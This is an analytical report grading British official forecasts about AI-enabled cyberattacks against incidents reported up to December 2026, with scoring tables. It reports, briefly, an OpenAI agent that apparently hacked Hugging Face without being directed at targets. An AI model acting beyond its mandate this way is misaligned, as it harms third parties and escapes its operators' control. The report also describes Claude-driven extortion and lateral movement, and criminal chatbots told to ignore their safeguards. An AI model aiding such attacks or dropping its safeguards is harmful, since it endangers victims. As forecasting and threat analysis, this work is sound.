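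As of December 2026, the government's forecast is wrong. It was about "computer hacking", and breaking into a system is hacking even if a person later decides what to steal. The forecast also wasn't limited to advanced attacks, so it doesn't matter that exploit_agent relies on flaws that software makers have already fixed. Someone who thinks an attack is complete only when the data has been stolen could reasonably say the forecast can't be judged until Google publishes more.

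The table below shows how the result changes under other readings. The reading in the last row is looser than any of the four set out earlier, but it is close to the way many headlines described GTG-1002.

| What counts as full automation | Start of 2025 | Close of 2025 | As of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI must also pick the target | Right | Right | Impossible to judge |
| **A person may pick the target (the reading used here)** | Right | **Right** | **Wrong** |
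| People may also approve steps during the attack | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Whether the forecast is graded at the start or the end of 2025 therefore matters only if "fully" allows for human approval. The ledger of reported attacks has none before 2025 in which AI did any of the attack work, so the forecast held at the start of 2025 however "fully" is read.

The forecast may still be holding on the strictest reading. The agent that knaithe used looked for its own targets, but the confirmed damage came from manual attacks. Google has confirmed automated break-ins with exploit_agent but hasn't made clear who or what chose the individual victims.

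Also in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Otto notes that the agent did not appear to be aimed at specific targets. The UK government defined a threat as involving an actor with intent, so if nobody meant the agent to attack, the incident falls outside the forecast, no matter how little human help the agent had.

The forecast may have come close to failing. Three and a half months before the deadline, a state-backed group using Claude needed people for perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the work, and some of that was a few minutes of reading and approving. If the group had let Claude attack a poorly protected target without asking for approval, Claude might well have succeeded at least once. But Claude's invented results were an obstacle to doing this reliably, and the first fully automated attack that Google identified came to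 light about ten and a half months after the deadline.

The true date may be somewhat earlier than Google's. Anthropic's September report describes GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal whose agents searched for flaws in companies' live web applications and exploited them without supervision. Anthropic did not report whether this part of the operation broke into anything by itself. The report covers operations Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so a success just before the deadline is conceivable, but no published evidence points to one.

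The government would have been wrong if it had made the same forecast for the end of 2026. The NCSC's narrower forecast of May 2025, that fully automated *advanced* attacks were unlikely up to 2027, fits the evidence better. People still directed the break-ins in GTG-20006, the most sophisticated operation in these disclosures, while the most automated one targeted victims who were slow to install updates.

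### Lateral movement

The NCSC gave lateral movement its lowest ratings for any stage of an attack. Those ratings seemed sensible in January 2024, when models quickly lost track of long tasks.

GTG-1002 contradicts the rating for skilled attackers. Once people had approved the use of stolen credentials, Claude tried them across databases and other internal systems, worked out what each one gave access to and chose where to go next. In one successful break-in, it had already mapped the victim's whole network. Even if Claude did only half the share of hands-on work that Anthropic estimated, it gave the attackers far more than minimal help.

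There are two good arguments for a milder verdict. First, a state-backed group already has people who can move through a network, so it might have reached the same places without Claude, only more slowly. AI would then have given the group more throughput but no new capability. Second, the NCSC predicted in its text that AI would make existing techniques in this area more efficient while human expertise remained essential, which describes GTG-1002 rather well. Anyone who grades the text instead of the ratings could call the forecast right at its deadline of 24 January 2026.

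The ratings are still the better basis for grading, because they were the NCSC's only statement of how large the effect would be. The NCSC also counted efficiency as uplift at other stages, such as exfiltration. A group that works on several networks at once while its staff spend minutes on approvals has made the same kind of gain, and probably a bigger one.

Few attackers had made this gain by then. Only 6.5% of the accounts in Anthropic's study had used Claude for lateral movement, though this figure doesn't measure how much it helped those who tried it. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, experienced people with an agent were about four times as likely as those without one to find weaknesses in the internal network.

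The prediction that AI would not help novices at all cannot be judged as of the deadline. The RAND trial found no clear benefit for them, but it did not test agents, and disclosures from that period rarely establish how skilled an attacker was. The claim as a whole is wrong because the half about skilled attackers was wrong.

By December 2026 both halves of the forecast had proved wrong. Anthropic's September report covers several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. They typically gave Claude a stolen credential and a general goal, then left it to explore the victim's systems, write the necessary scripts and keep trying until it was done. Anthropic found that they often did not understand the systems they were stealing from. One of them used a single stolen developer credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems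 in about three hours.

Another affiliate used agents for nearly all of the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Some of these criminals were not beginners and had built elaborate systems for finding credentials. But if a person can steal from a network without understanding it, attackers no longer need skill in lateral movement. The follow-up to the RAND trial also supports this, since an agent with simple instructions completed every attack chain.

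More capable groups used agents in similar ways. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. Once the group had access to an internal network, its AI assistant listed the machines, collected credentials and used them to move to the next machine. People took part most directly at this stage, and only against victims in China.

Lateral movement has also become very fast in some cases. In late August 2026 attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, which is office printing software. Another campaign began four days after the flaws became public and hit hundreds of organisations. The security company GreyNoise believes the attackers used language models to build the exploits for this second campaign. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that in one case they went from their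 first foothold to domain administrator, an account that controls a whole Windows network, within minutes. An ordinary script can be that fast on a badly configured network, so the speed alone doesn't prove that a model was choosing the steps.

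## Grading the forecasts on who would gain and how much attacks would grow

In October 2023 the UK government was almost certain that generative AI would let less sophisticated attackers do things they previously couldn't. The NCSC was more reserved, judging it highly likely that advanced uses would stay limited to attackers with good data, expertise and money, though it was almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to everyone else. It was also almost certain that AI would make attacks more numerous and more damaging.

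| Claim | At the deadline | As of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novices manage attacks that were beyond them (UK government) | Partly right | Right |
| Advanced uses stay with actors who have data, expertise and money (NCSC) | Wrong | Wrong |
| Capable groups sell AI-enabled tools to anyone (NCSC) | Partly right | Partly right |
| Attacks become more numerous and more damaging (NCSC) | Partly right | Partly right |

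### One extortionist and 17 organisations

In July 2025 a single criminal used Claude Code to break into organisations, steal their data and demand money not to publish it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) says the operation, which it calls GTG-2002, may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month. They included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The demands started at $75,000, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that they sometimes exceeded $500,000.

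The attacker used Claude at every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords, helped the attacker move through networks and disguised malware as ordinary Microsoft programs. It also did work that criminal groups normally give to people, reading the stolen financial records to estimate how much each victim could pay and writing ransom notes that quoted the victim's own figures. For each victim, it drew up a plan with several ways to make money, such as selling the data or blackmailing individuals named in it.

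Anthropic concluded that one person with AI can now have the impact of a whole criminal team. It is plausible that one person can now do a team's work, because someone working alone without AI would need many days just to read the files of 17 organisations. Whether one person can do as much harm as a team is less certain, since Anthropic did not report how many victims paid.

The GTG-2002 attacker was probably not a beginner. They gave Claude standing instructions that included their preferred methods, a checklist for each new network and rules for choosing targets. They could have copied these from a criminal manual, but someone who had never broken into a network would have struggled to know which parts to keep. The case is therefore better evidence that AI lets competent criminals do more than that it helps novices.

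This attack is also the clearest evidence against the NCSC's forecast that advanced uses would remain with well-resourced actors. The attacker apparently had some expertise, but used a commercial coding tool that somebody else had trained. The attack counts as advanced even though its methods were ordinary, because the test requires only more than phishing or simple malware, and breaking into a series of organisations with an agent is well beyond that. The forecast was wrong at its deadline of 31 December 2025.

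Cases from 2026 strengthen this verdict. In the spring, a lone French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, think tanks and media. According to Anthropic, the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, the codes that give paying customers access to an AI model. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites. The exploit worked against at least four victims. The hacktivist's agents took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, and some of the records included people's political opinions.

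GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, went further. Its agents examined the software of security products and network equipment around the clock, wrote exploits for suspected flaws and tested them on the group's own copies. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several new flaws through tests in its own laboratory.

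Expertise seems to have remained more important than data or money. One of the two students had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws and attributed the danger to its use by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". The NCSC's forecast that attackers would need all three resources was therefore only partly wrong, because only data and money turned out to be unnecessary.

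### Ransomware from a seller who could barely program

The best test of the government's forecast about novices is the case of a criminal in Britain who began selling ransomware on underground forums in early 2025. Anthropic found that the seller had only basic coding skills and apparently depended on Claude for the difficult parts, such as encryption and evading security products. The packages cost between $400 and $1,200.

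This was capability uplift for the seller, who couldn't have written working ransomware without AI but was now supplying it to others. Criminals as a whole gained much less, because a beginner could already rent ransomware from an established group such as Qilin. Anthropic also reported no victims. The government forecast that novices would carry out attacks, but this seller is not known to have carried out any.

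Anthropic's report also describes North Korean workers who got remote engineering jobs at technology companies under false identities, to earn money for the country's weapons programmes. They seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without Claude, but they kept their jobs. Earlier workers in the scheme had needed extensive training. This is strong evidence that AI can substitute for skill, though the offence is closer to employment fraud than to hacking.

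The experiments from before the deadline add little evidence, because RAND's trial was inconclusive about novices. The teenagers who attacked the Japanese company Kaikatsu Frontier in January 2025 would be a good example, but the evidence that they used AI is weak.

The forecast was therefore partly right at the end of 2025. Novices were doing things they couldn't do before, but no well-documented case showed a novice completing an attack that would have been impossible without AI. If the ransomware seller counts as an attacker, the forecast was right.

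### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

Evidence from 2026 filled that gap. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50014, often did not understand their victims' systems and let Claude explore them.

The criminals took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records, and published it online to pressure the company to pay. They also reached an airline's systems that held records of tens of millions of passengers. One affiliate broke into a software company and, through it, took the data of roughly 200 of its customers.

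These criminals were both capable and careless. One of them, known as frkoo, built a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that the developers had left inside, but also exposed their own server's address and several of their own passwords. frkoo also ran a shop for stolen payment cards under a web address that imitated the French national police. Another affiliate, after breaking into and extorting two companies, claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to them.

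Anthropic calls some of these people advanced, so they were not all novices, but they lacked the skill that the attacks used to require, finding one's way around an unfamiliar network. This and the agent's success in the follow-up to the RAND trial are enough to call the government's forecast right as of December 2026. The weak link between skill and risk in Anthropic's 832 accounts also supports the forecast.

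### Criminal chatbots and stolen access

The NCSC predicted a trade in AI-enabled tools, but that trade had begun before its forecast came out. In July 2023 the email security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards sold on a criminal forum. It ran on GPT-J, a free model from 2021 that was far weaker than GPT-4. The seller closed it within weeks, after press coverage, but others were already advertising rivals such as FraudGPT, which cost $200 a month.

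Later products often ran on existing models from AI companies rather than models built for crime. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold under the WormGPT name and found that one ran on Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other on a model from the French company Mistral. The sellers had added instructions to ignore the models' safeguards. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that Xanthorox, advertised as an AI purpose-built for attacks, relied on several commercial products, including Gemini.

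A buyer of such a chatbot gets an ordinary model that refuses less often. This is useful to a criminal whose requests keep being refused, but it adds no ability that the underlying model lacks. The chatbots did help with phishing emails and simple scripts, but they probably helped little with anything harder. The sellers were also not obviously "capable groups". The forecast was therefore partly right at its deadline of 24 January 2026. AI-enabled tools were on sale to anyone, as predicted, but there is little evidence that they made buyers much more dangerous.

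Stolen access to the best commercial models became more valuable during 2026. Anthropic describes criminal groups whose only aim is to steal customers' AI keys, which they sell through brokers and unauthorised resellers. An attacker who uses such a key pays nothing for the model, and the activity appears under the legitimate customer's name. Some of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took a victim's AI keys during a break-in and used them to attack other organisations, in one case for about three weeks.

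Some sellers in this market defraud their buyers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude but gave buyers a different model. Its software also stole the buyers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

### Free attack frameworks

Many attackers no longer have to buy a tool, because free "agentic offensive frameworks" spread rapidly in late 2026. These programs connect a language model to hacking tools and let it run an attack. Their developers mostly present them as aids for security testing. ARTEX, which became the most popular, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using it, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

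ARTEX's developer removed the code from GitHub on 8 October, but an English translation appeared there the same day. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Fewer than ten new panels appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the removal.

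The researchers counted 8,427 internet addresses, not attackers. A panel that moved to another server counted twice, and many panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers. Half the panels were reachable for no more than about eight days. The removal may not have caused the increase, because ARTEX was also getting a lot of press attention at the time. But even if only one panel in twenty belonged to a criminal, criminals would have had more than 400.

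The NCSC correctly predicted that attackers without much skill would get AI-enabled tools, but it was mostly wrong about how. It expected capable criminals to build the tools and charge for them, whereas the most important ones came from developers who gave them away. As of December 2026, the forecast that criminals would sell such tools remains partly right. Someone who counts stolen access to a model as an AI-enabled tool could fairly call it right, because Martin reports that the NCSC named illegal resellers, along with cheap open models, as a reason attacks had become less expensive.

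### Where Anthropic and the NCSC disagree

Anthropic wrote in its September report that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. The passage's heading made the stronger claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) took this to mean that state hackers had lost their advantage in skill.

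Two months later the NCSC seemed to take the opposite view. Its post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is about attacks on organisations by people using frameworks such as ARTEX. As Martin reports, the NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses these attacks exploited were new. It added that the tools the agents used "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", which presumably means a typical attacker could get the same tools anyway.

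Yet the NCSC also wrote that the frameworks contributed to "an uplift in capability". Both remarks can be true, because an agent can help a beginner a great deal even when the tools it runs offer nothing new. A scanning program finds the same weaknesses whoever runs it, but a beginner may not know which of its 500 results matters or what to do next, and an agent can decide that for them.

The NCSC found that agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run at scale. Anthropic observed much the same, so one person can now do work that used to require a team.

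The NCSC and Anthropic disagree about tooling. The NCSC thinks ordinary attackers already had the tools they needed, so there was little gap to close. Anthropic thinks individuals can now make tools that only well-resourced groups could make before, and the hacktivist's WordPress exploit and the undergraduates' suspected zero-days support this view. Both could be right about the attacks they saw, because Anthropic picked out its most notable cases, while the NCSC was describing the attacks that organisations had been reporting since September.

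The larger disagreement is about how close a lone attacker has come to a state, and Anthropic's word "collapsed" is too strong. Lone attackers and small groups did match the Russian operation GTG-20006 in number of victims, and perhaps in the amount of data they stole. There is much less evidence that they matched it in stealth. GTG-20006 kept rebuilding its malware to escape detection and reached some of its targets through the companies that ran their hotels' Wi-Fi. The frameworks in the NCSC's cases were easy to detect, and frkoo left passwords exposed. Stealth matters far more to a spy who wants to stay in a ministry's network for a year than to a criminal who can copy a database in an afternoon.

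The question would be settled in Anthropic's favour if a lone attacker used AI to make up for missing skills and stayed hidden for months in a well-defended network. No published case fits that description. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might put more emphasis on stealth, so this could change quickly.

The models are improving. On 1 December 2026, a week after its post about familiar weaknesses, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise the AI Security Institute had built, although the institute had not planted a flaw for them to find. This result concerns capability in a test, so it doesn't contradict what the NCSC had written about the attacks it was seeing, but it suggests that attackers may not have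 to rely on familiar weaknesses for much longer.

### Did attacks become more numerous and more damaging?

Checking the NCSC's forecast of more numerous and more damaging attacks requires figures that go back to 2023. The agency's annual reviews, which cover years ending in August, are a natural place to start. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, gives the latest figures.

| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents that needed NCSC support | Nationally significant incidents |
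|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,005 | 371 | 62 |
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Whether attacks grew depends on the measure. Between 2023 and 2025, reports fell by 14%, incidents that needed support rose by 16% and nationally significant incidents more than tripled. Nationally significant incidents then fell by 61% the following year. A change that large in a single year may partly reflect how the NCSC classified incidents, and all the figures depend on victims reporting them.

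The fall in British incidents is a reason to doubt that national totals measure the effect of AI, because attackers' use of agents was growing quickly at about the same time. In the ledger of reported attacks, cases in which AI did some of the attack work itself rose about sixfold from 2025 to 2026, though those years don't match the NCSC's exactly.

Other long series have different weaknesses:

- **Ransomware payments** fell from a record of about $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. Police had disrupted LockBit, then the most active ransomware group, in February 2024, and another large group closed soon afterwards. Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report* (2025) also found that police action had affected the ransomware business, though the threat remained volatile. Payments also depend on how many victims refuse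 to pay.
- **Verizon's share of breaches that began with an exploited software flaw** was 14% in its 2024 report, 20% in 2025 and 31% in 2026. A share can rise because other kinds of breach become rarer. It had also nearly tripled in the 2024 report, largely because criminals exploited one file-transfer program, MOVEit, in 2023. They needed no AI for that.
- **Mandiant's investigations** took more than 450,000 hours in 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2025. This shows how much work one company had, which depends on its sales and on how complicated the cases were, as well as on the number of attacks.

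The evidence that attacks became more damaging is somewhat better. CyberSmart's *6 key takeaways from the NCSC Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes the 2025 attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op as the NCSC's high-profile examples. Constantin reports that an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover that year cost the company about £196 million directly, and that the NCSC thought it had contributed to Britain's low growth of 0.1% in the third quarter. No published evidence shows that AI made any of these attacks possible, but they would still count as a success for the forecast under the NCSC's own circular indicator.

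The agency's publications show the danger of that indicator. NCSC (2024), its annual review for the forecast's first year, already stated that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, although reports had fallen slightly that year and investigators had tied few attacks to AI. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its latest review, more cautiously describes AI as "already beginning to reshape" the threat and highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient.

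### What CrowdStrike counted

The security company CrowdStrike publishes a narrower measure than a count of all attacks, covering only those by "AI-enabled adversaries". These attacks rose by 89% in 2025, according to *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026). Palmer opens by describing this as a near doubling of AI-enabled attacks, but the count may include attacks that these adversaries carried out without AI.

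CrowdStrike's method resembles that of the withdrawn MIT paper on ransomware. Suppose ten groups each carry out ten attacks a year. If a security firm knows that three of them use AI, it counts 30 attacks by AI-enabled adversaries. If it learns a year later that six do, it counts 60. The count has doubled, although the groups are attacking no more often. This effect could account for some of CrowdStrike's 89% increase, because firms became much better at recognising AI use during 2025.

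Even when an attack certainly used AI, the AI may have made no difference. One of CrowdStrike's examples is LameHug, its name for PROMPTSTEAL, the malware that APT28 used against Ukraine. CrowdStrike found that LameHug was not meaningfully more effective or sophisticated than traditional malware. More generally, it found that attackers used AI to improve existing methods, not to invent new ones. The 89% figure is decent evidence that more attackers were using AI, but it doesn't show how many additional attacks AI caused.

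### The first national counts of attacks by agents

Governments began to report attacks by AI agents in the autumn of 2026. Switzerland announced its first five confirmed cases in late November. Four of the attacks succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity, water and telecommunications suppliers, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption.

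The success rate of four in five may be too high, because it comes from victims who noticed an attack and volunteered to report it. An organisation whose defences stopped an agent at the first attempt might never have known that it was an agent. All five reports arrived within days of each other, which suggests a sudden increase in attacks, in attention to them, or both. The Swiss authorities also found that the number of freely available AI attack tools had nearly doubled since October, but that count doesn't measure how widely the tools were used or how much harm they did.

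Italy's national response team saw agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours. In India, attackers changed business records and approvals so that companies' own payment systems made unauthorised payments. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that agents cut the time between first access and final damage in one campaign from days to a few hours. India's cybercrime centre put the losses from attacks on banks and financial companies at tens of millions of rupees or more, though the country's national response team did not publish a total.

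On 3 November, Britain's NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements are compatible because the first was about exploiting newly found software flaws, whereas many of the attacks in the second used leaked passwords, badly configured systems and missing login checks. AI-assisted attacks could therefore increase before the rise in newly found flaws had any effect.

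These reports link real break-ins to AI, and they come from several governments with no product to sell. They are much better evidence than anything available in January 2026, although the governments published few details that outsiders could check.

The forecast that attacks would become more numerous and more damaging was partly right at its deadline. Serious incidents in Britain had increased by August 2025, and AI had contributed to some harm, as GTG-2002 and the Arup fraud show. But the number of reports had fallen, ransomware payments had dropped in 2024, and the most damaging British attacks had no known connection with AI. Someone who gives most weight to nationally significant incidents could call the forecast right.

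As of December 2026, AI's contribution is no longer in serious doubt, but the growth in total attacks is still uncertain. In the latest British figures, only nationally significant incidents are above their 2023 level, and those figures end just before the rise that the NCSC reported in the autumn. The forecast is still partly right, and the next annual figures could well show that it is fully right.

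### What would measure AI's share

AI's effect on the number of attacks is the difference between the attacks that happened and those that would have happened without it. Annual totals count only the attacks that happened, so the same totals can be consistent with different effects. Suppose a country had 1,000 attacks in 2023 and 1,100 in 2025. If attacks would have grown by 10% without AI, AI added none. If police operations would otherwise have reduced the total to 800, AI added 300, three times the recorded increase.

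A complete count of AI-assisted attacks would at least set an upper limit on how many attacks AI added. An attack that could not have happened without AI must have used it, so if 400 of the 1,100 attacks used AI, then AI added at most 400. It may have added far fewer, because many of those attackers would have gone ahead without it. No such count exists, since investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

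A better method would be to follow the same attackers as their access to AI changes. Labs know when they banned particular accounts, and investigators sometimes know how many victims a group had before and after. If a group fell from 20 victims a month to 8 after a ban, while similar groups that kept their access fell from 20 to 16, the ban would account for about 8 of the 12 fewer victims a month. Police action, holidays and changes in reporting should affect both the banned group and the others, and so largely cancel out.

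This comparison can exaggerate AI's effect because labs tend to catch attackers when they are unusually active, and such attackers would probably slow down afterwards anyway. It can also understate the effect, because a banned attacker can switch to another company's model, as an attacker in Biasini's study did after a refusal.

Researchers could instead compare different kinds of break-in. Agents are good at finding leaked keys and missing login checks, but they are no help to someone who steals a laptop or bribes an employee. AI would be the likely cause if break-ins that agents can help with grew much faster than the others after frameworks such as ARTEX spread, and if other explanations, such as a new stock of leaked passwords, didn't account for the difference. Insurers and investigation firms already record how attackers got in, so this would be easier than persuading labs to match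 their bans with victims' records.

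## Scoring the forecasters

In January 2024 the NCSC thought advanced uses of AI in cyberattacks were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". Miessler's ledger contains no attack before 2025 in which AI did any of the attack work, so the forecast was right at its deadline, although the ledger may be missing some attacks because the states most capable of them are also the hardest to catch. The forecast would be wrong if its deadline were December 2026.

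| Claim | Forecaster | Probability | At the deadline | As of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI won't fully automate hacking | UK government | 25–35% that it would | Right | Wrong |
| Novices manage attacks that were beyond them | UK government | 95–100% | Partly right | Right |
| Criminals won't make novel malware | UK government | None | Right | Wrong |
| Flaw discovery is immature | UK government | None | Right | Wrong |
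| AI helps most with phishing | NCSC | 95–100% that it helps; none for "most" | Partly right | Partly right |
| AI helps with software flaws, but experts remain essential | NCSC | 55–75% that it helps; none for experts | Right | Partly right |
| Advanced uses won't arrive before 2025 | NCSC | 25–35% that they would | Right | Wrong |
| Advanced uses stay with actors who have data, expertise and money | NCSC | 80–90% | Wrong | Wrong |
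| AI gives little or no help with lateral movement | NCSC | None | Wrong | Wrong |
| Organised crime gains little in malware and exploits | NCSC | None | Impossible to judge | Wrong |
| Evasive malware needs a model trained on exploits | NCSC | None | Impossible to judge | Wrong |
| Capable groups sell AI-enabled tools to anyone | NCSC | 95–100% | Partly right | Partly right |
| Attacks become more numerous and more damaging | NCSC | 95–100% | Partly right | Partly right |
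| AI use in intrusions stays limited | Cantos and colleagues (Mandiant) | None | Right | Wrong |
| An attack credited to ChatGPT | IT managers (BlackBerry survey) | 51% of respondents for one year, 78% for two | Wrong after one year and after two | Partly right |
| States already use ChatGPT for hacking | IT managers (BlackBerry survey) | 71% of respondents | Impossible to judge | Right |

At their deadlines, six of the 16 claims were right, four partly right and three wrong, and three were impossible to judge. As of December 2026, two are right, five partly right and nine wrong.

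### The Brier score

Counting verdicts ignores how confident the forecasters were. Someone who gave 30% to an event that happened made a smaller mistake than someone who gave it 1%. The Brier score takes this into account:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and *n* is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a score above 0.25 is worse than giving every event even odds.

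The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten forecasts from the US Weather Bureau, after three of which it rained. On today's scale the forecasts scored about 0.095, while someone who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. (Brier's own figures are twice as large, because he also counted the error on "no rain".)

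Because errors are squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance and says so, their expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, where lower is better. Saying 0% to sound decisive raises it to 0.30, and retreating to 50% raises it to 0.25. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tried to beat the system with unjustified certainties was "fooling nobody but himself". Statisticians call scoring rules with this property "proper", and the psychologist Yates explains that people think such rules discourage hedging.

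### Four official forecasts

Only the two British government forecasts state probabilities that can go into the formula. The score also needs a clear yes or no, which rules out claims that were partly right, unless the part with a probability has a clear outcome of its own. The phishing claim is one of these, since AI did make social engineering more effective even if that wasn't where it helped most. Five claims have both a yardstick term and a clear outcome at the deadline. The example below uses four of them. It leaves out the NCSC's forecast that AI was likely to help with software flaws, because the same "likely" also covered malware and lateral movement and so isn't a probability for software flaws alone. With the midpoint of each term's range, the four score as follows:

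| Event | Forecaster | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes social engineering more effective | NCSC | 0.975 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| AI fully automates hacking by the end of 2025 | UK government | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Advanced uses arrive before 2025 | NCSC | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Advanced uses stay with actors who have data, expertise and money | NCSC | 0.85 | 0 | 0.7225 |

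The mean score is about 0.226 (lower is better), only slightly better than assigning 50% to every prediction. The NCSC's three forecasts average 0.271, slightly worse than that baseline, while the UK government's single forecast scores 0.09.

The last row accounts for four-fifths of the total error, and its verdict is open to dispute. Expertise still seemed to matter, so someone who thinks that was the forecast's main point could score it as correct. The mean error would then fall to about 0.051, which is very good.

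Other defensible choices also change the result:

| Change | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.226 |
| Advanced uses did stay with well-resourced experts | 0.051 |
| "Fully automated" allows people to approve steps during the attack | 0.326 |
| Most favourable end of each yardstick range instead of the midpoint | 0.191 |
| Least favourable end of each range | 0.264 |
| The NCSC's software-flaw forecast added | 0.205 |
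| Four more claims, with partly right counted as "happened" | 0.128 |
| The same four, with partly right counted as "did not happen" | 0.485 |

The last two rows add the software-flaw forecast, which came true, and three "almost certain" forecasts that were only partly right. Those three concern novices, the sale of AI-enabled tools, and the number and impact of attacks. The penalty for an "almost certain" forecast is close to zero if it comes true and about 0.95 if it doesn't, so counting "partly right" as right or wrong affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

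The benchmark of 0.25 is also debatable. Only one of the four events happened, so someone who had given each a 25% chance would have scored 0.1875, better than the British government. But nobody could have known in advance what share of the events would happen, and that share depends on how the events are worded. If the last event had been "advanced uses spread beyond well-resourced experts", two of the four would have happened, and the best constant forecast would have been 50%, which scores 0.25.

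### Why four claims can't show calibration

A single forecast at 85% can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, whether it succeeds or fails, because about 15% of a well-calibrated forecaster's 85% forecasts should fail.

If the British probabilities were exactly right and the four outcomes were independent, a score of 0.226 or worse would still occur by chance about one time in four.

The four claims are linked and amount to little more than two separate questions. All but the phishing claim depend on how soon AI became good at the harder parts of an attack. If capable agents had arrived a year earlier, hackers might well have both fully automated an attack by the end of 2025 and found advanced uses before 2025. The mean score would then have been 0.426. If those two events always happened together or not at all, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score 0.226 or worse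 about 42% of the time.

Weather forecasters can check their calibration because they make many similar forecasts. Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained after 7% of the forecasts below 20%, but after only half of those at 80% or more, so the forecasters were overconfident about rain. In 2023, nobody made close to 85 comparable forecasts of AI-enabled hacking.

### Comparing the forecasters

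The UK government has the best record at the deadline, with three claims right and one partly right. It was right about the direction of change and, narrowly, about the timing. It also expected AI to amplify existing risks more than it created new ones, which fits what has happened so far. Constantin reports that the NCSC's latest annual review found that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still used known flaws, stolen credentials and social engineering. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways. These figures are weak support, because they would look much the same if AI had changed nothing. Two of the government's successes are also partly due to loose wording, since it called novel malware only "less likely" and described flaw discovery as less mature "at this stage".

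The NCSC has a worse record partly because it made nine of the 16 claims. It was right about the direction of change. Three weeks before Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed the first state-backed cases, it reported that attackers of every type were already using AI. Its timing was right for 2024, but it underestimated the pace of change in 2025, when agents began to do skilled work. It also wrongly expected advanced attacks to depend on good training data.

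By May 2025 the NCSC had corrected much of this. It said that most groups would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open-source models. It also said that skilled criminals were highly likely to get around the safeguards on these models and on AI-enabled security-testing tools, and to offer the results as a service. That is close to what happened in 2026, except that the most important tools were free. The correction counts in the NCSC's favour, although neither the 2024 forecast's score nor any other score reflects it.

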